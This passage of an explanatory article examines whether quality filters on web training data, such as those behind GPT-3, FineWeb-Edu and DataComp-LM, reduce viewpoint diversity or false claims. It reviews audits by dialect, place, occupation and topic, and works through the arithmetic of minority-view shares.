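# Does filtering training data for quality narrow the range of views a model holds?

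## What is a quality filter, and what would count as a narrower range of views?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly from text that its developers collect from the public web. The developers discard most of that text, and they choose what to keep largely by using a quality filter, which is a rule or a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that decides which documents enter the training text. Models trained on well-selected text do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the same amount of unselected text. But a procedure that keeps one or two pages in a hundred may also change which opinions appear in the training text, and how often. It might remove false claims, unpopular ones, or both.

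### How a web page gets into the training text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens), which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 20 of every 100 passages that begin "A higher minimum wage will" go on to predict lost jobs, the best-scoring model gives that continuation a probability of 20%. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) uses an idealised model of unlimited capacity, which would reproduce the distribution of its filtered text exactly. Real models fall short of that,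 and how closely they follow their text on matters of opinion is an empirical question.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers and human or automated preference judgments. Post-training can also shift a model's opinions, so the clearest evidence about filters comes from comparing base models that differ only in their pretraining text.

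Most raw training data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) estimate that it holds around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added each month. Suppose one of those pages contains a 600-word post from a café owner's blog, which argues that a planned rise in the minimum wage will lead to job losses in her town. The page also has a navigation menu, a cookie notice and a dozen comments.

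*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents every step that such a page would go through to enter FineWeb, an open dataset from Hugging Face. Software first extracts the text from the page's code and drops most of the menu. A blocklist of web addresses removes adult sites. A language classifier then scores the text, and only pages with an English score of at least 0.65 go on. Rules on length and repetition come next. Typical rules, listed by Albalak and colleagues, discard pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, and pages where a single repeated line makes up more than 30% of the text. Some pipelines also use a blocklist of words. C4, an older dataset, dropped any page that contained even one entry from a published list of obscene words. This method also removes legal and medical pages by mistake.

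The café owner's post passes all this and reaches deduplication, which removes copies. FineWeb's method, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and reduces them to 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any one group, and FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen copy. The probability that a single number matches is s, the share of the two documents' combined set of sequences that appears in both, so the method catches a pair with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. That is 77% when the share is three-quarters and about 5% when it is half.

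Deduplication changes how often each opinion appears, even though it doesn't select text by opinion. A press release on a thousand sites now counts once, the same as the café owner's post. Deduplication can also lower quality. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, the tenth of an old snapshot that remained was worse than the nine-tenths they removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords, because people copy good text more than bad. The team settled on deduplicating each snapshot separately.

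FineWeb then applies rules about page layout. For instance, it drops documents in which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, or in which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. Penedo and colleagues chose the cut-offs by comparing more than fifty statistics between a better and a worse batch of web text, then training small models to see which ones helped. The three rules they chose remove about 22% of the tokens. None of the steps so far depends on what the café owner argues, although the layout rules would remove more of the pages expressing a view if people mostly wrote about it in short, unpunctuated lines.

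### Three ways to score a page

The last step is a scoring model, and here the content of the page begins to matter.

To filter web text for GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier trained to distinguish random web pages from a reference corpus, the text that a filter treats as good. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the method. The reference corpus consisted of Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) to find out whose writing it rejects. They trained it on 240 million words from the reference sources as positive examples and the same number from Common Crawl as negative ones. The classifier is a simple logistic regression that gives each word or short word sequence a weight, adds up the weights for a page and converts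 the sum into a score between 0 and 1. It distinguished the two kinds of text correctly about 92% of the time on held-out examples.

GPT-3's developers filtered pages at random, with higher-scoring pages more likely to be kept. For each page they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small values and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded one minus its score. With their setting of α = 9, the chance of keeping a page is (2 − score)⁻⁹, which is 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 1 in 512 for zero. *The Pile* (2021), which describes another large dataset, reports that applying this rule to a whole crawl keeps 59% of the text at α = 1, 24% at α = 3 and 6% at α = 9. Most newer filters use a hard cut-off and discard every page that scores below it. This could entirely remove an unusual opinion written in an unusual style, where GPT-3's rule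 might have kept a few examples.

A perplexity filter needs only examples of good text. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, trained a small model on Wikipedia to predict each word from the four before it, and then ran it over web pages. Perplexity measures how badly the predictions go:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(word i | previous four words) )

where N is the number of words. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. Wenzek and colleagues sorted the pages in each language into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. Journalism and other well-written text ended up in the head. But the tail also held perfectly valid text whose vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and forums full of specialist jargon. The team therefore chose not to delete anything on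 the basis of the score. Later builders of datasets were less cautious, and some kept only the low-perplexity text. The café owner's dozen commenters would not have helped her.

An educational classifier is trained on a language model's ratings of how educational pages are. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. The prompt focused on primary and middle school material because highly technical pages would otherwise have scored highest. Rating trillions of tokens this way would have been far too expensive, so the team trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of the ratings and used the rest to check it. They rounded the smaller model's scores to whole numbers and kept only pages that scored 3 or more, which cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Training on the filtered data raised a model's score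 from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

An opinion piece about wages in one town probably gets a 1 or a 2, but it might score higher if it were written in a different style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 or 7% of all the pages went from being rejected to being accepted. The rewriting model may have changed some content by accident, so the exact figures are rough, but scores rose in all 26 subject areas and with two other educational classifiers. Part of the problem lies in the original ratings, which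 came from a language model. On 100 pages picked because their scores had moved the most, human raters gave on average 0.77 points less than that model.

So what do these scores measure? Albalak and colleagues concede that "high-quality" has no clear definition for training text, and that in practice it means text that humans wrote and probably edited. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a more recent survey, puts factual errors, bad grammar and faulty formatting together under "low-quality data", as if one filter would catch all three. Nait Saada and colleagues make the matter more precise. An ideal classifier gives a page the score

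s = p_ref / (p_ref + p_web)

where p_ref is the probability of finding such a page in the reference corpus and p_web the probability of finding it in the raw crawl. Only the ratio counts. A page that is typical of Wikipedia but just as typical of the web scores 0.5, while a page that is rare in both but four times as likely in the reference corpus scores 0.8. The filter thus moves the training text away from the ordinary web more than it moves it towards the reference corpus. In their experiments, strict filtering improved test results and yet could leave a model worse at predicting the reference corpus as a whole. They conclude that the score has more to do with style and subject than with any general notion of clean text. Truth enters only so far as it travels with those things.

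Developers choose among filters by how well models trained on the filtered data perform. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared several filters under the same conditions, using the average score over 22 tasks. Basic rules and deduplication alone scored 27.5, a perplexity filter 29.0, prompting a language model to judge whether each page is helpful 28.6, and a simple classifier 30.2. The best reference corpus was a mix of instruction-and-answer examples and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, which scored 41.0 in a larger test, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia. Stricter filtering also helped, with scores of 41.0 for keeping the top 10% of pages, 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. The researchers also found that human judgments of quality were of little use for picking good training text.

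"Quality" has come to mean whatever raises test scores. The eight tests that Penedo and colleagues used to tune FineWeb are all multiple-choice, with one correct answer per question. A filter could therefore remove every page on one side of an ongoing dispute without necessarily lowering a model's scores on such tests.

### How little survives

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, gives the fullest recent account of how much data is removed. Its developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules and the language check cut these to 38.8 billion, removing exact copies cut them to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The final training mix contains 3.15 billion, or about 1.2% of the original. Other developers kept a similar share. Li and colleagues went from 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion (1.6%),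 and GPT-3's developers went from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

These percentages overstate how much the quality score alone removes. In Olmo 3, most of the removed text is spam, foreign-language text and duplicates, and the stage that sorts by quality and topic removes about two-thirds of what reaches it. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), the first checks left 48% of documents, and the language check accounted for most of the removals.

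Selection can also determine how often a page appears in the training data. The Olmo 3 developers sorted their web text into 24 topics and 20 quality levels within each topic, then set how often each of the 480 groups would appear. An example in their paper drops the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web text. Views common in the favoured sources therefore make up a larger share of the training data, both because their pages are kept and because those pages are repeated.

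### What it means for a model to hold a view

Researchers can measure a language model's views without settling whether it believes anything. But "view" has at least three senses here, and a filter may affect one without affecting the others.

Whether a model's range of views is narrow depends on whether one counts its default answer, the spread of its answers, or the positions it can state well when asked. The default answer is its reply to a plain question. The spread appears when someone asks the same question many times and samples the model's words at random, according to its own probabilities. A user can test the third by requesting the strongest case for a position. On the café owner's subject, a model might reply by default that moderate rises in the minimum wage eliminate few jobs, give that reply 97 times out of 100, and still write an excellent brief for the other side on request.

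Research on pluralism in AI draws similar lines. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if its answers to a question are spread like those of a given population, and steerably pluralistic if it faithfully takes on a perspective when asked. Its third kind, Overton pluralism, concerns a response that covers the whole range of reasonable answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the distributional condition as

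P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the frequency of that answer in a human group g. The same paper insists that each kind of pluralism needs its own evidence. A good brief on request is no proof of a balanced spread, and a model that changes its answer when told to speak for some group has not thereby represented the group faithfully.

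### Four things a filter might change

The falsehood rate is the share of checkable claims in a text or a model's answers that are false. It is the outcome most people have in mind when they hope better data will make better models.

Viewpoint diversity measures how many distinct positions on a question are represented and how evenly. Two positions at 50% each are more diverse than the same two at 95% and 5%. Representation of dissent is separate from diversity, and means that views held by a minority of the relevant experts or public, whether or not they are true, appear in a form their holders would recognise. A corpus with five major schools of thought and a sixth held by 2% of experts can lose the sixth with hardly any change in overall diversity. It can also lose everything the sixth school's supporters wrote and keep the view in name only, through its critics' summaries.

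A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. On a contested question, informed people disagree and there is no accepted answer to check against, so calibration has to mean that the model's spread of answers matches the spread of informed opinion. The formula for distributional pluralism expresses this, with informed people as the group g. If economists split 60 to 40 on some question and a model's answers split 95 to 5, the model is badly calibrated even though none of its answers is false. The spread of informed opinion is estimated from surveys and is itself uncertain.

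The value of keeping dissenting views in the training data depends on the kind of question. On a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, the dissenting claim is false, so removing pages that assert it should reduce the number of false claims in the training text. There is still reason to keep some of these pages, because a model trained without them may be poor at explaining what is wrong with the claim, but much less is lost by removing them than by removing dissent on a contested question. When a question is contested, we can't assume that removing the minority's pages has the same benefit, because nobody can say whether those pages are the mistaken ones. Most of the difficult cases are questions that one group regards as settled and another does not.

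### The arithmetic of a minority view

How much a filter shrinks a view depends on retention rates. The retention rate is the share of documents of a given kind that the filter keeps. Let m be the minority view's share of the documents on a question before filtering, r_min the retention rate of its documents and r_maj that of the majority's. Its share afterwards is

m' = m·r_min / (m·r_min + (1 − m)·r_maj)

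The numerator is what remains of the minority's documents, and the denominator is everything that remains. Dividing the surviving minority by the surviving majority gives a more telling form:

m' / (1 − m') = [m / (1 − m)] × (r_min / r_maj)

Only the ratio of the two rates affects the share. A filter that discards 99% of pages doesn't change the balance of views if it discards them all at the same rate, while a lenient filter can change it a lot if its rates differ. When pages must pass several steps, the ratios multiply, so three steps that each keep minority pages at nine-tenths of the majority's rate reduce a view's share from 20% to 15%. If developers repeat favoured pages, the formula still holds with r as the average number of copies. Severity does affect how many pages remain. A filter that keeps 1.2% of pages leaves about 12 of a view's 1,000 pages, which may be too few for a model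 to learn to state the view well.

Suppose there are 1,000 documents on one question, 800 supporting the majority view and 200 supporting the minority view. For simplicity, each document is either entirely true or entirely false, and 100 are false.

In case (a), the filter keeps 10% of majority documents and 6% of minority documents, perhaps because the minority tends to write on blogs and the majority in newspapers. A tenth of each group's documents are false, and within each group the filter keeps true and false documents at the same rate. In case (b), a tenth of each group's documents are again false, but the filter selects only on truth, keeping 10% of true documents and 5% of false ones. Case (c) uses the same filter as (b), but with 40 false documents on the majority side and 60 on the minority side.

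| Case | Majority documents kept | Minority documents kept | Minority share (before: 20%) | Falsehood rate (before: 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Filter responds to the view or its style | 80 | 12 | 13% | 10% |
| (b) Filter responds to truth, errors evenly spread | 76 | 19 | 20% | 5.3% |
| (c) Filter responds to truth, more errors in the minority | 78 | 17 | 17.9% | 5.3% |

Case (a) narrows the range of views without improving accuracy. Case (b) nearly halves the falsehood rate without reducing the minority's share, so improving accuracy doesn't require narrowing. Case (c) does both, but the minority's share falls only because a higher proportion of its documents were false. Its share of the true documents is 15.6% both before filtering (140 of 900) and after (14 of 90).

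Filtering can reduce a view's share of the documents without changing the model's default answer. Suppose a filter keeps documents expressing one view at six-tenths the rate of documents expressing its rival. If the first view starts with 20% of the documents, it falls to 13%, and the rival view remains the most likely answer from a model that answers in proportion to its training text. If the first view starts with 52%, it falls to 39%, and the model's most likely answer changes to the rival view.

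The cases also assume that someone can tell which documents are false, but on a contested question people may disagree about that. If the checkers count the minority's central claim as an error, they will mistake a filter of type (a) for one of type (c) and record the narrowing as a gain in accuracy.

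## Whose writing and which subjects do quality filters remove?

Researchers would have to label pages by the view they express to find out whether a filter keeps one view at a lower rate than another. Most published audits label something easier, such as where the writers live, which dialect they use or what a page is about. The best-known audits date from 2021 to 2024 and largely cover older filters, such as GPT-3's, but people still rely on them. For example, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites two of them as its evidence that quality filters exclude whole communities and subjects.

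### Place, wealth and dialect

Web pages rarely contain much information about who wrote them, so Gururangan and colleagues used high school newspapers, because a school's postcode links its articles to census data. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high schools published between 2010 and 2019, scored each article with their copy of GPT-3's filter, and averaged the scores for each school. They then used a regression on 968 of the schools to estimate how the average score changes with one feature of a school or its area when the other features stay the same.

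On a scale from 0 to 100, schools in entirely rural counties scored 6.9 points lower than similar schools in entirely urban ones. Scores were 1 point higher for every 17-percentage-point increase in the share of local adults with a degree, and 1 point higher for every doubling of local home values. Larger schools scored slightly higher than small ones, and public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones.

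Each of these effects is modest, but they add up. The regression predicts that writing from a school in a fully urban county, where 70% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, will score about 13 points higher than writing from a school in a fully rural county, where the figures are 15% and $100,000. Location accounts for 6.9 points of the gap, education for 3.2 and home values for 3.0. Under GPT-3's rule for keeping pages, a page that scores 0.43 has a 1.7% chance of being kept, and one that scores 0.30 has a 0.8% chance. So for two schools at extremes like these, the filter could keep one school's writing at about twice the rate of the other's.

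However, these features together explain only 14% of the variation in average score between schools (R² = 0.14). They must explain even less of the variation between single articles, since articles from the same school also differ. The sample includes only schools that used one particular website template, and student journalism may not resemble the rest of the web.

Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also had higher average scores. When Gururangan and colleagues added the 2016 Republican vote share to the regression, each additional 10 percentage points was associated with a score 1.1 points lower, and the effects of rural location and home values were no longer statistically significant. These features are too closely correlated for the regression to separate their effects reliably. The team left vote share out of its main model because it considered wealth and geography more likely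 than parents' politics to shape students' writing. Vote share also measures how adults in a county voted rather than what student articles argued, and a school paper in a Republican county may consist mostly of match reports.

Dialect made a much larger difference in C4, the older dataset filtered with a blocklist of obscene words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the dataset with and without this filter. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. They estimated dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The list removed 42% of the documents that were most likely in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned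 English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

Dodge and colleagues also checked which identity terms were associated with a page's removal. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association, well ahead of terms for race and ethnicity. Some of these pages were pornographic, which the list was meant to remove. But in a sample the researchers read, 22% of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Only 31% of all the documents the list removed fell into largely sexual groups. The rest included pages on medicine, law and politics, among them legislative discussions of same-sex marriage.

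The same list still has this effect on newer web text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested it on sentences from a 2024 crawl, along with three other filters for hateful, toxic or sexual content. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the C4 list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61% and 47%. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than cisgender people (5.7%), because it doesn't contain words associated with transgender people. Two annotators who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure can't be generalized to the web as a whole.

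Developers can drop word lists, which are a crude tool, but African American English remains scarce in more recent data too. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found it under-represented and often misrepresented in modern open datasets. Educational classifiers are unlikely to help. Penedo and colleagues used perplexity, where lower is better, to compare how well models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu predicted various kinds of text. Perplexity rose from 247 with FineWeb to 575 with FineWeb-Edu on tweets in African American English (a factor of 2.3), and from 99 to 192 on tweets in white-aligned English (a factor of 2.0). This suggests that perplexity rose mostly because tweets are unlike educational pages, whoever writes them, and that the dialect had a smaller additional effect. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was also worse at predicting Reddit posts and better at predicting academic papers.

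### Individuals and organisations

Quality filters may also remove some people's writing because of its style. In a separate regression on 10,000 opinion articles from the school papers, Gururangan and colleagues found that articles containing "I", "we", "you" or similar pronouns scored 5 points lower than comparable articles without them, and that doubling an article's length added 9 points. People use the first person when they describe their own experience, as the café owner does when she writes about her payroll, so GPT-3's filter might keep corporate websites and remove personal ones.

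In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found that all ten filters they tested favoured individuals' pages over organisations', though they too had expected the reverse. They gathered 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page, and used the self-descriptions to sort the sites by subject, by country, and into 2.6 million belonging to individuals and 7.7 million belonging to organisations. They then ran six quality filters and four language classifiers on one other page chosen at random from each site. For instance, a set of rules on length, repetition and symbols from DeepMind's Gopher model, also used for FineWeb, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'.

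This is partly because organisations run most online shops, whose pages may be little more than lists of products. But even among sites on the same subject, individuals kept their advantage with every filter except a classifier that used pages cited by Wikipedia as its reference corpus. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with fewer common words such as "the" and "that". The pronoun penalty may well apply to individuals' pages too, but if so, their longer and more connected prose seems to have outweighed it.

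Among individuals, the filters favored some occupations over others. Lucy and colleagues simulated a strict filter that keeps only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, so a filter that ignored occupation would keep about 10% from each one. The classifier that used GPT-3's reference corpus kept 38% of pages by self-described correspondents and 36% of those by game designers. In a more lenient simulation that discarded only the lowest-scoring 10%, the same classifier discarded 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors'. A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone kept 33% of sopranos' pages in the strict simulation and, in the lenient one, discarded 20% of pages by women who described themselves as "momma". Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower with all five filters that use a trained model, although the relationship was weak.

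Geography mattered most for the language classifiers. One of them removed pages associated with East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mix English with another language, and in others the classifier misclassified English text full of foreign names as another language. However, the team found no significant link between a country's scores and the size of its economy.

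### Subjects

For most of the quality classifiers, a site's subject mattered more than who ran it or where. Lucy and colleagues ran a regression on subject, continent, page length, whether the country was mainly English-speaking, and whether the site belonged to an individual or an organisation, and found that many subjects had larger effects than either continent or type of owner. The reference corpus largely determines which subjects a classifier favours. When only the top tenth of pages were kept, a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 32% of pages from news and media sites, while one trained on Wikipedia kept 26% of pages from research and university sites. The results for occupations show a similar pattern, since correspondents write news.

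The subject of an essay can strongly affect its quality score. Gururangan and colleagues ran GPT-3's filter on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, in which each candidate discusses one of eight statements. Essays on whether most advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 0.74 on average, while essays on whether the best way to travel is in a group with a guide averaged 0.05, perhaps because candidates wrote about their own holidays. The filter's scores were almost unrelated to the grades human examiners gave (a correlation of 0.12). The filter also scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower than amateur fan fiction.

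The most useful evidence on filters in recent use comes from Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*. They trained small models to sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats (types of page, such as a personal blog or a news article), and labelled 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text. They then filtered the text separately with the educational classifier behind FineWeb-Edu and the best classifier from DataComp-LM, keeping the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens each time.

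| Share of text (%) | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DataComp-LM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | | |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Finance and business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| *Formats* | | | |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
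| Comments and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Essays, editorials and similar non-fiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The educational classifier nearly quadrupled the share of science and technology and cut entertainment to a fifth of its original share. History, which is not in the table, grew fourfold to 9.0%. Penedo and colleagues saw a similar shift when they grouped 50,000 pages from each of their own datasets by topic. FineWeb-Edu had more pages on education, history and politics, and fewer on business, film and travel.

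The two filters also had different effects on informal writing. The educational classifier roughly halved the share of comments and forum posts, while the DataComp-LM classifier raised it by half, probably because its reference corpus included Reddit posts. The share of personal blogs fell with the educational classifier and rose slightly with the DataComp-LM one. Whether quality filtering removes ordinary people's writing therefore depends on the filter, and the GPT-3 results don't show whether newer filters do.

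Most of a filter's effect may come from changing the mix of topics. To test this, Wettig and colleagues built training sets that copied each filter's mix of topics but chose the pages within each topic at random. They did the same for formats, and for topics and formats together, then trained a model with about 1.4 billion parameters on each set. The educational classifier had raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6 to 54.2. Copying its topic mix alone reproduced 29% of that gain, copying its format mix alone 33%, and copying both 84%. The DataComp-LM classifier had raised the average to 55.1, but copying its topics, formats and both reproduced only 9%, 16% and 35% of the gain. On MMLU, the topic mix alone accounted for more: 55% of the educational classifier's gain and 41% of the DataComp-LM classifier's.

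The educational classifier therefore helps mostly by changing which subjects and types of page a model trains on, while the DataComp-LM classifier helps mostly by choosing particular pages within a subject and format. This difference matters for viewpoint diversity because a developer can see a shift in topics in a table like the one above and reverse it by setting the proportions by hand, but the table won't show whether a filter keeps more of one side's pages within a topic. Even the educational classifier does a good deal of selection within topics and formats. Perplexity on held-out web text rose from 12.1 to 14.7 when Wettig and colleagues used the filter itself, but only to 12.9 when they copied only its mix of topics and formats, so the filter must change the text in other ways too.

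Which subjects lose out also depends on the test a developer wants to do well on. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of topics that would most help with MMLU, and separately for the best mix for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Science and technology made up 26.3% of the MMLU mix and 2.3% of the HellaSwag mix, while home and hobbies rose from 1.1% in the MMLU mix to 16.5% in the HellaSwag mix.

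### When lost voices mean lost views

To draw a conclusion about views from the audits, one needs to know how views are spread across the social groups or types of page, because neither a group nor a subject corresponds to a single view. Rural students disagree with one another, and a page about religion may come from a believer or a critic.

Take two opposed views, A and B, and two types of page, which a filter keeps at rates r₁ and r₂. Let q_A be the share of view A's pages that are of the first type, and q_B the same share for view B. If the filter takes no account of the view itself, the difference between the two views' retention rates is

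r_A − r_B = (q_A − q_B) × (r₁ − r₂)

The audits measure how much more often a filter removes one type of page than another, but the effect on the balance of views also depends on how much views differ between the two types. If rural and urban writers were equally divided on gun control, a filter that discarded nine-tenths of all rural writing would leave the balance on that subject unchanged. They probably aren't equally divided, so the concern is reasonable, but the size of the effect can't be worked out from the audits alone.

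The minimum wage, the café owner's subject, shows how a shift in topics could alter the balance of views. Wettig and colleagues classed pages about taxes and regulation under finance and business, and pages about campaigns and legislation under politics, so arguments over the minimum wage could fall under either. The educational classifier kept business text at 0.49 times its average rate and politics text at 1.08 times. As an invented example, suppose three-quarters of the pages arguing that a higher minimum wage costs jobs are business pages and the rest are politics pages, while the opposite argument has these proportions reversed. If both arguments start with the same number of pages, the educational classifier reduces the job-loss argument's share from 50% to 41%, and the DataComp-LM classifier reduces it to 42%. If both arguments were split between business and politics pages in the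 same proportions, neither filter would change the balance.

The formula also assumes that the filter keeps both views at the same rate within each type of page, which may be wrong. A classifier that responds to vocabulary could keep the rural pages that sound most like a city newspaper, and those may also be the ones that express the newspaper's views. The formula would then understate the loss. Selection within a type of page could also favour the minority view, for example if its supporters write longer and more careful posts because they expect hostile readers.

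A view can also stay in the training data after a filter removes the writing of the people who usually express it. If a trade association publishes a formal report on wage costs in small cafés, a model may learn the argument from it even if the data includes nothing by café owners. The view then keeps some of its share of the data, but café owners may not recognise it as their own, because the report leaves out reasons that only they would give. Filtering matters most for views that only a small group has written down, since removing the group's pages would remove the view as well.

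None of these audits checked whether the pages a filter removed expressed different positions from the pages it kept. The TOEFL essays came close to allowing such a check, since every candidate could argue either side of a debatable statement. Gururangan and colleagues analysed the scores by statement and by grade, but not by which side the candidate took. In the 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues recorded 54 sentences that annotators wanted to keep for expressing a political viewpoint. None of the four filters flagged one of these sentences, which accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in large numbers of foreigners as part of a voter drive. But this is a single example, the filters were meant to catch harmful content, and the team leaves political belief to future work. Counts of left- and right-leaning documents come closer to a direct test, although a general political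 leaning is not a position on a particular question.

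## Do quality filters remove false claims?

Many researchers expect better training text to make models more truthful. The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual argument that misinformation in the pretraining text could lead a model to give false answers, so developers should train on high-quality text. Because nobody can check trillions of tokens by hand, the survey discusses automatic methods. Its first example is GPT-3's filter, which favours web pages that resemble a reference corpus of Wikipedia, books and popular news. The argument holds only if pages that resemble these sources are also less likely to be false.

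### Quality scores and accuracy

Gururangan and colleagues checked this by scoring news articles with their copy of GPT-3's filter. They collected 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low, using ratings that another team had taken from a website that rates news media. The two sets of scores had almost the same distribution, and many articles from unreliable outlets got high scores. The difference was not significant on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions (p = 0.085).

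The samples were large enough for the test to detect quite a small gap. A p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a largest gap of about 1.9 percentage points, so at any cut-off, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed would differ by no more than that. If 50% of the reliable articles passed, at least 48% of the unreliable ones would too. A two-point gap could still matter under a very strict cut-off, which might keep 4% of one group and 2% of the other.

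The ratings describe outlets, though, and an unreliable outlet also prints many true stories, which makes any difference harder to find. The test also compares news only with other news, so it doesn't show how the filter would treat an online shop selling miracle cures compared with a hospital leaflet. But readers are most likely to believe false reports that are competently written, and GPT-3's filter seems almost useless against those.

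One would expect this from a filter that adds up weights for words, because an invented story about a stolen election uses much the same words as an accurate story about a fair one. Among the school newspapers' opinion articles, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher (out of 100) than food articles with the same length and pronoun use.

Newer classifiers are neural networks that take word order into account, but style still affects their scores. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, the scores rose. Rewriting a false claim doesn't make it true, so the higher scores can't reflect greater accuracy. Even with a stricter threshold of 4 out of 5, the FineWeb-Edu classifier let in about 1% of the pages because of the new style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people with an agenda could exploit this to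 get their pages into training data. The human raters in that study were also judging educational value, so their disagreement with the labelling model isn't evidence about false claims either.

*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines why pages fail the quality filter for an English web dataset of the same name from the Chinese company Meituan. A model with 300 million parameters rates every page for writing, coherence, completeness, logic, safety, knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, but not for accuracy. The filter then drops any page that scores too low on writing, coherence, completeness or safety, which reduced the dataset from 34.2 billion to 23.2 billion pages. Pages failed mainly because of their format, such as garbled text or broken sentences, rather than factual errors or poor opinions. The filter affected adult sites, online communities, games and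 reference pages most, and hardly affected pages about religion.

Hand-written rules can work against accuracy. One common rule discards pages with too few alphabetic characters, in order to catch garbled text. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that it also discards pages of mathematics and science because they contain many symbols. They loosened this rule and several others, so that the rules kept 87% of pages instead of 33%.

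A quality filter probably can't check facts. The FineWeb-Edu classifier has 110 million parameters and can process only 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words. To detect that a page gives the wrong dose of a drug, it would need the right dose stored in its parameters. It can catch false claims that appear alongside signs of low quality, such as bad spelling or sales talk, and it probably removes many of them, but none of these three teams measured how many.

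### How much false text there is to remove

Filtering for truth can only help much if false claims are common in the unfiltered data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) searched unfiltered Common Crawl text for pages related to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used GPT-5 mini, a language model, to classify each page as supporting the correct answer, refuting it or doing neither.

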